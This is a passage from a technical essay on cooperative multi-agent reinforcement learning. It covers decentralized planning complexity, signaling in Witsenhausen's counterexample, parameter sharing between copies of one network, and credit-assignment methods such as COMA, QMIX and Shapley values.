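| Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) | One agent | Partial information about the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents | Its own partial information | NEXP-complete |

Algorithms can solve P-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory but probably take exponential time. Checking a proposed solution to a NEXP-complete problem may itself take exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve NEXP-complete problems, and solving one probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. With three or more agents, the decentralized decision problem stays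 NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the full state.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a square grid so that all neighboring tiles match. The grid can be enormous even if its description is short, because a 100-digit binary number can specify its width. In the game, the environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The team scores 0 if the two answers could belong to the same correct tiling and −1 otherwise. For example, agents shown the same position must name the same tile to score 0.

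An agent that saw both positions would only have to name two tiles that fit together. Two agents that cannot see each other's position can be sure of scoring 0 only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid. Planning for the team is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. In a POMDP, a single agent can summarize everything it has observed as probabilities for the current state. A team member in a Dec-POMDP needs more than these probabilities, because it also has to predict its teammates' actions, which depend on observations it never made.

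Joint planning can therefore be hard even when all team members share a goal. The result concerns the hardest cases, so particular teams may be much easier to plan for. Still, a team's failure to find the best joint policy is not by itself evidence that its members have conflicting interests.

### Actions that double as signals

In a team that is not static, one member's action can give another member information. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed how much this matters with a problem that has only two decisions. In the version that later researchers used as a benchmark, the problem begins with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. An early controller sees the number exactly and may change it. A late controller sees the new number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and has to guess the new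 number. The team's total penalty is 0.04 times the square of the change, plus the square of the error in the guess.

The problem looks simple because the costs are quadratic, the random variables are Gaussian, and the new number is the old one plus the change. A single controller that remembered everything would do best with linear rules. For the two controllers, the best linear rules cost 0.96 on average. In one such solution, the early controller shrinks every number by about 4 percent, and nearly all of the cost comes from errors in the guess.

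Witsenhausen's alternative moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. A starting value of 3.2 moves by 1.8, which adds about 0.13 to the cost. The late controller almost never confuses the two possible values, because they are ten standard deviations of noise apart. The average cost falls to 0.404, nearly all of it from moving the number. The early controller's action serves as a signal, although the controllers have no separate channel for messages.

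Ho noted in a 2008 review that the best linear solution is a person-by-person optimum, meaning that if either controller keeps its linear rule, the other's best response is also linear. To improve on it, the early controller has to start sending a code and the late controller has to start reading it. Later researchers found much better codes for the benchmark. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports one with a loss of about 0.167, a staircase with seven main steps, each divided into smaller segments.

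*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) established when signaling of this kind outperforms linear rules. If the starting number has a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, linear rules are always best. Above that, they are best only if the cost factor for changing the number is high enough. In the benchmark, this factor is 0.04 and would have to be about 3.9 for linear rules to be best. Wherever linear rules are not best, the early controller's exact optimal rule is too irregular to write down as a staircase with finitely many steps, or as any other function from a very broad class. Lu and Li do not claim that simpler rules must perform noticeably worse.

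The difficulty arises because the later controller does not know what the earlier one knew. Linear rules are again optimal in Gaussian teams with quadratic costs if every member whose observation depends on a teammate's action also knows what that teammate knew, a result Lu and Li credit to Ho and Chu. The problem recurs in longer chains. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies a series of controllers in which every action before the last changes both the number and what the next controller sees.

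Warehouse robots could signal in a similar way by waiting at the end of an aisle, where a teammate may see them. An inefficient and apparently pointless move therefore does not show that a trained robot has a goal of its own.

### The climbing game

Teams also face obstacles other than hidden information. In the climbing game, two members each choose one of three actions, knowing everything about the game except their partner's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

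| | Robot 2 plays A | Robot 2 plays B | Robot 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Robot 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Someone choosing both actions together would pick A for each robot. If the robots instead learn separately and begin by acting at random, robot 1's average payoff is −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C. Robot 2's averages for the same actions are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore drift toward C, and when both play it the payoff is 5. Once robot 2 usually plays C, robot 1 can raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B. Robot 2 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B, after which neither robot can improve the result alone.

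Experimenting does not help much. Suppose that each robot plays B in nine-tenths of the rounds and picks one of the three actions at random in the rest. When robot 1 tries A, its partner plays B 28 times out of 30, so A earns about −27.6 on average. Both robots try A in only one round in 900. Even if robot 2 switched between A and B, A would be robot 1's best action only if robot 2 played A more than 73 percent of the time.

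Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. A learner judges an action by its average result across many partner actions, so an action that is tolerable with most of them can score higher than one that is excellent with the right partner action.

If the robots choose probabilities instead of single actions, their choices vary continuously, but Radner's theorem still does not apply because the expected payoff is not concave. If both robots move gradually from B to A, the team's expected payoff must fall below 7 before it reaches 11. It is −10.5 when each plays A half the time. Randomizing is useful only for learning. Yüksel and Saldi prove that a static team cannot improve on its best fixed rules by randomizing.

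The Z pairs in Gardner and Grafen's theory were stuck below their best for much the same reason, since a rare X almost never met the Y it needed. Learners may be able to escape this by judging each action by the highest payoff it has ever brought. A robot that did so would prefer A as soon as it had once received 11, but with noisy rewards it would also favor actions that had done well only by luck. Natural selection cannot use this method, because the spread of X depends on how many offspring its carriers actually have, not on how well the best pair did.

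### Rewriting the team as one coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) showed in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* how to turn many team problems into a problem for one decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all members share. The coordinator gives each member a prescription, a rule for turning that member's private information into an action.

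Suppose two robots can both read an order board that shows one of two messages. Each robot also sees whether its own aisle is clear, and then either fetches a shelf or waits. A complete rule for one robot covers four combinations of message and aisle state, so there are 16 possible rules per robot and 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator reads the board first, so it only needs to choose a rule for each robot that covers the two aisle states, such as "fetch if the aisle is clear, otherwise wait". There are four such rules per robot, which makes 16 pairs for each message. Finding the best plan therefore means comparing 32 pairs in total instead of 256.

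The method also works over many time steps if the members put some of their past observations and actions into a shared memory that nobody forgets. The coordinator uses this memory to track the joint probability of the environment's state and the members' private information. Its problem is then a POMDP, which standard methods solve by working backward from the last step. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every member has the common information and can work out the same prescriptions.

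Nayyar and colleagues contrast this with the common method of improving one member's rule while everyone else's stay fixed, then moving on to the next member. That method stops at a person-by-person optimum, as the robots in the climbing game did at 7. The coordinator chooses all the prescriptions at once, so it would have both robots play A.

The difficulty that Bernstein and colleagues found remains under this construction. A robot with five actions and ten possible pieces of private information has almost 10 million possible prescriptions, and each additional robot multiplies that number. If the members share nothing, the coordinator has to choose their complete rules in advance. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes the common-information approach as a method for a subclass of decentralized problems.

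Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy in their model corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. This holds for bad policies as well as good ones. For example, the two robots stuck at 7 correspond to a coordinator who tells both to play B. The correspondence therefore doesn't show that a team with a common payoff is really a single agent, that it pursues its payoff well, or that anything inside it represents the goal.

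The coordinator also knows less than the members do together, because it never sees their private observations. Modelers can split agents as easily as they merge them. In a general model developed by Witsenhausen and used by Yüksel and Saldi, every action belongs to a separate decision maker, so even one person with perfect memory counts as a new decision maker at each step.

The construction supports the claim that if a team in this class has found its best joint policy, it behaves as a single rational planner with the common information would direct it to. Treating the team as one goal-directed agent should then predict its behavior well, which is the behavioral test of agency that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed. The same approach would wrongly predict A for the robots stuck at 7, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained team passes the test. Philosophers who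 discuss team reasoning in the Hi-Lo game suggest that the members themselves must ask what "we" should do, but that is a separate question.

In trained teams, the training program is the closest real counterpart to team theory's planner, because it adjusts every member's policy before the team starts work. The members may therefore carry out a plan made for the whole team even though no planner is present when they act.

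## The mathematics of shared parameters compared with clonality

One update to shared weights changes every robot that runs the network, much as one genetic change affects every member of a clonal group. The direction of the update depends on how the training program assigns credit. A common team reward leads to updates that improve the team's result, but a shared network trained on individual rewards can learn behavior that harms its own copies.

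### One gradient for every copy

Suppose *n* robots run a network with weights θ. Robot *i* observes *o*ᵢ and takes action *a*ᵢ with probability π(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ; θ). Each robot makes its own random choice, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the members' probabilities. This is also how Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the joint policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

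log π(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ; θ) = log π(*a*₁ | *o*₁; θ) + … + log π(*a*ₙ | *o*ₙ; θ)

The team's expected reward *J*(θ) is the reward *R* for each joint action, weighted by the probability of that action. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, and a small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R* × (∇log π(*a*₁ | *o*₁; θ) + … + ∇log π(*a*ₙ | *o*ₙ; θ))]

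where ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the weights and E for the average over many trials. In a longer episode, the sum also runs over time steps. The warehouse itself adds no terms, because its response to a given action does not depend on the weights. A program can therefore estimate the slope from recorded episodes without a model of the warehouse. Algorithms that follow this slope are called policy gradient methods.

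Each term in the sum comes from one robot's experience, but all the terms adjust the same weights. If the team does well after robot 1 turns left at a blocked aisle, the other robots also become more likely to turn left when they see a blocked aisle. With separate networks, robot 1's turn would change only robot 1's behavior.

Pooling experience in this way can help a lot. In *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Hari and colleagues (2020) ran 11 learning algorithms on three cooperative tasks, with either one shared network or a separate network for each agent. In a pursuit task, the best shared network earned 621 points and the best separate networks earned 538. In a task where agents collect food and avoid poison, the scores were 74 and 18. They attribute the difference to agents with separate networks continually adapting to teammates that have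 already changed.

### A prisoner's dilemma between two copies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two copies of one network play it once. Cooperating lowers a copy's own reward by 1 and raises the other copy's by 3. The shared policy cooperates with probability *p*, and each copy makes its own random choice. We can calculate how training changes *p* from the gradient formula, without an experiment.

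Each copy loses *p* on average and gains 3*p*, so its expected reward is 2*p*. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that reward from 1 to 1.2, a slope of +2. A search that varies the shared weights as a whole therefore ends with both copies always cooperating. Natural selection among clonal pairs would favor cooperation for the same reason.

Now suppose the program credits each copy's action with that copy's own reward. If one copy cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the first copy's expected reward is 3*q* − *p*. Raising *p* lowers this reward, with a slope of −1. The same is true for the other copy and *q*, so both push the shared policy toward defection, where each receives 0 instead of the 2 it would receive if both cooperated.

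The table shows how the signs differ when *p* is the network's only parameter and equals 0.5. The slope of the log-probability is then +2 for a copy that cooperates and −2 for one that defects, and the four outcomes are equally likely.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Rewards | Copy 1's reward × copy 1's slope | Average reward × sum of both slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 and 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
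| Cooperates | Defects | −1 and 3 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 and −1 | 3 × (−2) = −6 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 and 0 | 0 × (−2) = 0 | 0 × (−4) = 0 |
| **Average** | | | **−1** | **+2** |

When each copy is trained on its own reward, the update leaves out the effect of its action on the other copy's reward. Cooperating lowers a copy's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, a net gain of 2 if both effects are counted. Hamilton's rule gives the same sum for clones, with *r* = 1, *B* = 3 and *C* = 1. Shared weights therefore align the copies' training incentives only if each action is also credited with its effect on the other copy's reward, as it is with a common team reward.

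Clones in nature avoid this problem because selection acts on inherited differences. If one member of a clonal pair defects by chance, its offspring do not inherit that defection. Reinforcement learning does learn from chance actions, so when one copy happens to defect and earns 3, the program makes defection more likely for both.

The result also depends on the copies choosing independently. If both used the same random number, they would always act alike. Cooperating would then earn 2 and defecting would earn 0, so even training on individual rewards would lead the network to cooperate.

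*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "policy heterogeneity", where agents can respond differently to the same observation, from "objective heterogeneity", where their reward functions differ. Under individual rewards, the two copies have objective heterogeneity but not policy heterogeneity.

### What others have proved and observed

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for agents that share a network but receive individual rewards. On average, the shared update is the one that would improve a randomly chosen agent's reward if all the others kept their current policy. The target of this training is therefore a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all agents use the same policy and none gains by departing from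 it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect.

Vadori and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, prove that training gets there in games where every profitable departure from the shared policy also raises some overall measure of skill. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, with the probability of defecting as the "skill". This was not a problem for them, because they wanted to simulate a market of self-interested merchants. Sharing weights reduced the computation needed without making the merchants cooperate.

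Separate networks behave in the same way. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives the average change in an independently learning agent's probability of cooperating, and finds that the direction of this change depends on whether cooperating or defecting brings the agent more reward.

The same split appears in very large populations. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, considers drivers who choose between two roads. One road always has a cost of 1, and the other has a cost equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. A program can train a single policy against the current traffic, let every driver use it, update the traffic and repeat. If this settles down, everyone takes the second road at a cost of 1, because no driver takes into account the congestion they cause. A planner who chose one policy for the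 whole population would send half the drivers down each road, for an average cost of 0.75. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, describe an algorithm that can reach either kind of solution. It learns the value of actions and the behavior of the population at different speeds, and the ratio of these speeds determines which solution it finds.

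*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) reports results that appear to conflict with the calculation, but it used a different kind of game and learning algorithm. In its experiment, 900 agents on a grid played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their four neighbors. All used one network, and each agent's reward was the average payoff from its own games. Cooperation stayed high when the agents explored little and fell as they explored more. The agents could see their neighbors' previous moves, so cooperating could raise an agent's later payoffs, which is impossible in a single game. The learning algorithm estimated the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient.

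Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the network's representations rather than to incentives. Their evidence is that cooperation held up much better when the network also received signals about exploration and training progress, although the payoffs were unchanged. Incentives could still play a role, because more exploration also makes neighbors' responses less reliable, which could reduce the later benefit of cooperating. The collapse was also worst when the payoffs strongly favored defection.

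The distinction matters for cooperative teams too, because engineers sometimes use individual rewards to speed up learning. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) reports that rewarding only the agents involved in a success can greatly shorten training. Gupta and colleagues still judged the results by the team's total reward, which is necessary because individual rewards can lead a shared network away from the team's best policy.

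### The cost of sameness

A common reward fixes the incentives but not another limit of shared weights. Kuba and colleagues show this limit with a game for an even number of agents, each of which chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if a specified half chooses 0 and the other half chooses 1, or the reverse. It earns nothing otherwise. The agents all observe the same thing, so a shared policy must give each of them the same probability *p* of choosing 0. The expected reward is

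2 × *p*^(*n*/2) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*/2)

This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Two agents earn 0.5 on average, four earn 0.125 and ten earn about 0.002. Agents with separate policies could earn 1 every time.

The game is deliberately hard because it specifies which agents belong to each half. If any five of ten agents could choose 0, the same coin tosses would succeed about 25 percent of the time.

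The gradient formula shows why training does not help. When ten agents succeed by luck, the gradient terms from five of them push the shared policy toward 0, and the terms from the other five push it equally hard toward 1. The terms cancel, so the network learns nothing from the success. With separate networks, each agent would become more likely to repeat the action it took.

Gardner and Grafen's case for clonal groups assumes that a single genotype can produce the best group trait. The corresponding assumption for networks fails in Kuba's game, because no single unlabeled policy can produce the best joint action.

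Retraining one agent may not reveal the problem. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) describe two identical taxis serving two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they make the same trip. The best shared policy is a coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing a coin, the team still averages 1.5 whatever the other taxi does.

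Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In a symmetric game with a common payoff, if no small change to the shared policy improves the result, then no single agent can improve it by changing alone, so the policy is a person-by-person optimum. The idea of the proof is that if one agent could gain by choosing some action more often, all the agents could shift slightly toward that action. A small enough shift would usually change only one agent's choice at a time, so the team would gain.

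The taxis' coin toss is also unstable once the agents no longer have to be identical. If one taxi starts to favor the trip home, the other does best by always driving to work. Emmons and colleagues searched for the best shared policies in randomly generated games and found one that was unstable in this sense in 36 to 60 percent of the games, depending on the number of players and actions.

Identical agents do worse than specialists on some tasks but not on others. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies teams whose members divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose four robots, each with one unit of effort, have four tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort any robot puts into it, and the team's reward is its lowest task score. Robots that all split their effort equally get a reward of 0.25, while four specialists,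 each on a different task, get 1. If each task's score is instead the robots' average effort, identical robots can do just as well as specialists.

### Agent labels and gene expression

Engineers can remove the limit in Kuba's game by giving each agent a label, such as the agent numbers that Gupta and colleagues added to the observations. With ten numbered agents, a shared policy can choose action 0 for agents one to five and action 1 for the rest, so the team earns a reward of 1 every time.

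Terry and colleagues call this technique "agent indication." They prove that a single policy can contain all the agents' individual policies if no two agents can ever make the same observation, because the observation then identifies the agent. Adding a label for the agent to each observation ensures that no two agents' observations are the same. For language models, a role description can serve as the label, as it does for the specialists in Avalon-M1.

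The proof shows that a suitable shared policy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. If the policy were a table with a separate row for each label, it would be equivalent to separate networks, and training could again get stuck at a person-by-person optimum. A neural network usually falls between full sharing and separate networks, because agents with different labels still share most of the computation. Labels also don't align the agents' incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, two labeled copies with individual rewards would still learn to defect.

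When agents with separate policies update at the same time, they can lower their shared reward even if each update alone would have raised it. Kuba and colleagues describe two agents whose shared reward is the product of their actions, which average −0.25 and 0.25. The first agent could raise the expected reward by increasing its action, and the second by decreasing its own, as long as the other didn't change. If both move by 1, their averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from about −0.06 to −0.56. Kuba and colleagues' proposed algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, avoid this by updating the agents one after another.

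A labeled network resembles a genome that produces different types of cell. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same body have essentially the same genes but express (use) different ones. Chemical signals and a cell's history influence which genes it expresses, much as a label influences which behavior the network produces. A change that improves one role can harm another because the roles share genes or weights. A mutation may affect every tissue that uses the gene, and an update based on robot 1's experience may alter weights that robot 4 also uses.

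The main difference is where the labels come from. An engineer numbers the robots before training starts. An embryo begins as a single cell and has to create differences between its cells as it grows, partly through signals between neighbors that start out alike. Agents without labels can sometimes become different too if they have a memory. Two agents that play Kuba's game repeatedly could toss coins until their choices differ and then keep those choices, which would take two rounds on average. Differences in what the agents observe can serve the same purpose. In Amir and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members had different policies lost their advantage as the agents' observations became richer.

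## The mathematics of dividing a team reward among its members

A common reward gives every member the same incentive but contains little information about each member's contribution. Engineers have devised several ways to divide the reward so that each member's training depends more on its own actions. Some keep the members' interests aligned, while others can bring back the conflict that a common reward removes.

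### One contribution among ten

Suppose ten robots make independent contributions to the team's score, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √10, and the correlation between one robot's contribution and the total is 1/√10, or about 0.32. In a team of 100, the correlation is 0.1.

Suppose that one of the ten robots can either fetch a shelf, which adds 2 to the score, or wait, which adds nothing. A program given the robot's own contribution would need only one trial of each action to measure the difference. The other nine contributions add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the team's score. A program given only that score would need 72 trials of each action to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, or 792 in a team of 100.

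The noise makes each update less reliable, but it does not bias training, because the teammates' contributions are unrelated to the robot's choice and cancel out on average. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out that the noise is worst when there are many agents and the others are still exploring.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

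A difference reward removes much of this noise by comparing the team's result with the result it would have had if one member had acted differently:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*) − *G*(*a*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

Here *G* is the team's result, *a* is the joint action, *a*₋ᵢ is the teammates' actions, and *c*ᵢ is a default action for member *i*, such as waiting. If contributions simply add up, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. The robot that fetches a shelf then receives 2, whatever the others do.

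In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer say a member's reward should have two properties. The first is alignment, meaning that any change in a member's action that raises its own reward must also raise the team's result. The second is sensitivity, meaning that the reward should depend strongly on the member's own action and weakly on everyone else's. A shared team reward is perfectly aligned but becomes less sensitive as the team grows. They compare it to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees in large ones can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

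Difference rewards are aligned because the subtracted term does not depend on the member's own action. Wolpert and Tumer call the version with a fixed default action the "Wonderful Life Utility", after the Frank Capra film, because the default can amount to removing the member from the world. Their "Aristocrat Utility" instead subtracts the average result over all the actions the member might have taken. It is usually more sensitive, but it is circular because the average depends on how often the member takes each action, which changes as the member learns from the new reward.

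Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an experiment in which 100 learning agents each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, so that the devices' errors would cancel out. Agents given a common reward learned poorly and did worse than a simple search method, while agents given the Aristocrat Utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the gap between the Aristocrat Utility and the search method grew to as much as a factor of 20.

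To calculate difference rewards, the program must know what would have happened if a member had acted differently, which can mean running an extra simulation for every member. Alignment also covers only one member's change at a time, so even a team whose credit is divided perfectly can get stuck when improving would require several members to change together, as the robots in the climbing game did.

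### COMA: a baseline for each member

Foerster and colleagues wanted to train teams in the video game StarCraft, where a program could not rewind a battle to try another action. Their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), uses a critic to estimate the alternatives. The critic's estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the team reward still to come if the members take joint action *a* in state *s*. Each member's action then gets the credit

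*A*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ π*ᵢ*(*a*′ | *h*ᵢ) *Q*(*s*, *a*₋ᵢ, *a*′)

where *h*ᵢ is the member's history of observations and actions, and the sum runs over all its possible actions *a*′. Suppose a robot fetches a quarter of the time and waits otherwise. Given what its teammates are doing, the critic estimates 10 for fetching and 6 for waiting. The baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, so fetching gets a credit of 3 and waiting gets −1.

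COMA's baseline resembles the Aristocrat Utility, but the circularity does no harm because the baseline does not change the expected gradient. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so their slopes sum to zero, and multiplying each slope by the same baseline leaves the sum at zero. With an accurate critic, COMA reduces the noise while still training every member on the common reward.

Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a similar method whose baseline was the same for all members. COMA won more often in all four types of battle. With five marines, for example, it won 81 percent of battles, while the other method won 71 percent. In the hardest type, COMA won 47 percent, the other method won 39 percent, and a simple hand-written strategy won 63 percent.

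COMA relies on the critic being accurate even for actions the member rarely takes. If the critic wrongly estimated 5 for fetching in the example above, the baseline would be 5.75 and fetching would get a credit of −0.75. Training would then make the better action rarer, which would leave less data for correcting the estimate. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to default actions for tasks where a program cannot list every possible action. Its baseline also measures a member's contribution accurately only if the critic has been trained enough on the default action.

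### VDN and QMIX: adding or mixing individual values

Another family of methods gives each member its own value function, which scores its possible actions from its own observations. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that the team's value is approximately the sum of these:

*Q*ₜₒₜ = *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + … + *Q*ₙ(*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

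Value-decomposition networks (VDN) are trained so that the sum of the agents' values predicts the team reward. Each agent's share of that sum is learned during training. In a task where two agents carried objects, each agent's value came to predict mostly the rewards from its own pickups and deliveries, although the program never received separate scores for the two agents.

After training, each member picks the action with its own highest value. This works if the separate choices also maximize the team's value, a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call "Individual-Global-Max":

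argmax *Q*ₜₒₜ = (argmax *Q*₁, …, argmax *Q*ₙ)

where "argmax" means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. A sum always meets this condition, but so do many other formulas. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, use a mixing network that can combine the individual values in any way, as long as raising one of them never lowers the total:

∂*Q*ₜₒₜ/∂*Q*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every member *i*

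QMIX keeps its mixing network's weights from being negative, which guarantees that the team's estimated value never falls when one agent's value rises. In one test, an agent first chooses which of two games both agents will play. The first always pays 7. The second pays 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN estimates the team's value by adding the agents' values, and the best additive approximation puts the payoff of 8 at only 6.5, so VDN chooses the first game. QMIX can represent the payoffs correctly and earns 8.

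QMIX still assumes that each member can rank its actions without knowing what its teammates are doing at that moment. This fails in a game that Son and colleagues used:

| | Robot 2 plays A | Robot 2 plays B | Robot 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Robot 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is robot 1's best action if robot 2 also plays A, and its worst otherwise. After training with random actions, both methods settled on outcomes worth 0. QMIX assigned a value of about −8 to every outcome that involved A, which is the average of one 8 and four −12s.

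QTRAN, Son and colleagues' method, drops both restrictions and found the 8. But Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Monotonicity* that such methods are often unstable or too complicated in practice. They instead removed QMIX's restriction and had the agents mostly choose the actions they currently rated highest. This version reliably found the best joint action in their matrix games and outperformed the restricted methods on larger benchmarks. They also offer a proof that training moves away from inconsistent solutions, but one step assumes that a single agent can always improve a joint action that is not the best. When both robots in the table play B, neither can improve the reward alone, so for games of this kind the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

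### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general way to divide a group's result among its members. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the result when it joins. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible joining orders.

Suppose moving a shelf earns the team a reward of 12 and requires robot 1, which has the only lift, and at least one of robots 2 and 3.

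| Order of joining | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds | Robot 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **2** | **2** |

The values add up to the full 12. Difference rewards that compare the team's reward with and without each robot would be 12, 0 and 0. Robots 2 and 3 would get no credit because either could replace the other, even though the team needs one of them.

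Calculating Shapley values exactly requires knowing what every possible subgroup would achieve. A team of 20 has more than a million subgroups, so in practice programs have to estimate the values.

Shapley values can also fail Wolpert and Tumer's alignment test. Suppose robot 1 can either carry small shelves, which adds 6 whoever else is present, or steady a heavy pallet, which adds 9 but only if both teammates are present. The full team does better if robot 1 steadies the pallet. But robot 1 joins last in only a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 3 for steadying the pallet and 6 for carrying the shelves. A robot trained to maximize its Shapley value would choose the shelves.

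### What language-model training uses now

COMA, VDN and QMIX date from 2017 and 2018, and researchers still build on them for games and simulated robots. Training for language models mostly grew out of methods for training a single model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 methods of credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and only four of them were designed for several agents.

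GRPO, a common method, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt out of four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 before scaling. Every token (word fragment) in that attempt gets the same credit, including those in any mistakes. Comparing attempts corrects for the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't separate one step's contribution from another's. Zhang considers this crude method workable for short answers but increasingly uninformative for agents, whose records can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Newer methods estimate the value of individual steps, train a model to score them, work out in hindsight what would have happened otherwise, or calculate Shapley values.

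Zhang also shows that if a program can restore the exact situation before a step, replace the step, and continue under the same conditions, the average change in the result is an unbiased estimate of the step's real effect. A written record alone may not be enough to tell even whether the step helped or hurt.

For example, suppose an agent asks a teammate to check its work on half of its projects, for an unrecorded reason, and every project succeeds. Perhaps the checked projects would have failed without a check, and the others would have succeeded either way. Or perhaps the checked projects would have succeeded anyway, and a check would have made the others miss their deadline. The records are identical in both cases, but checking every project instead of none would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second.

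### Three things called conflict

People use the word "conflict" for at least three different problems in a team:

- **Different preferences.** The members would do best under different outcomes.
- **Unknown causes.** Nobody knows which member caused the result.
- **Opposing updates.** The experience of different members pushes shared weights in different directions.

Bourke's definition of conflict in biology corresponds only to different preferences. A common reward rules these out by construction, at least for the training scores, but it solves neither of the other problems.

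Two robots' updates to a shared weight can oppose each other even when each is calculated to raise the team's reward. Suppose increasing the weight would raise the team's reward by 3 per unit through robot 1's behavior and lower it by 1 through robot 2's. The combined update increases the weight. Robot 2 then behaves slightly worse, but its score still rises with the team's. Sunehag and colleagues found another difficulty with shared weights in a game where one agent's apples earned the team 10 points and the other's earned 1. They attribute the difficulty to the tenfold difference in the values the network had to learn.

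A badly chosen individual bonus can make teammates prefer different outcomes again, even when they share a reward. Suppose robot 1 can either deliver one shelf itself or clear an aisle so that robot 2 can deliver three. Both robots get one point for every delivery, and each also gets a bonus of *b* for every shelf it delivers itself. Robot 1 gets 1 + *b* for delivering the shelf and 3 for clearing the aisle. If *b* is greater than 2, robot 1 does better by delivering the shelf, although robot 2 and the team do better if it clears the aisle.

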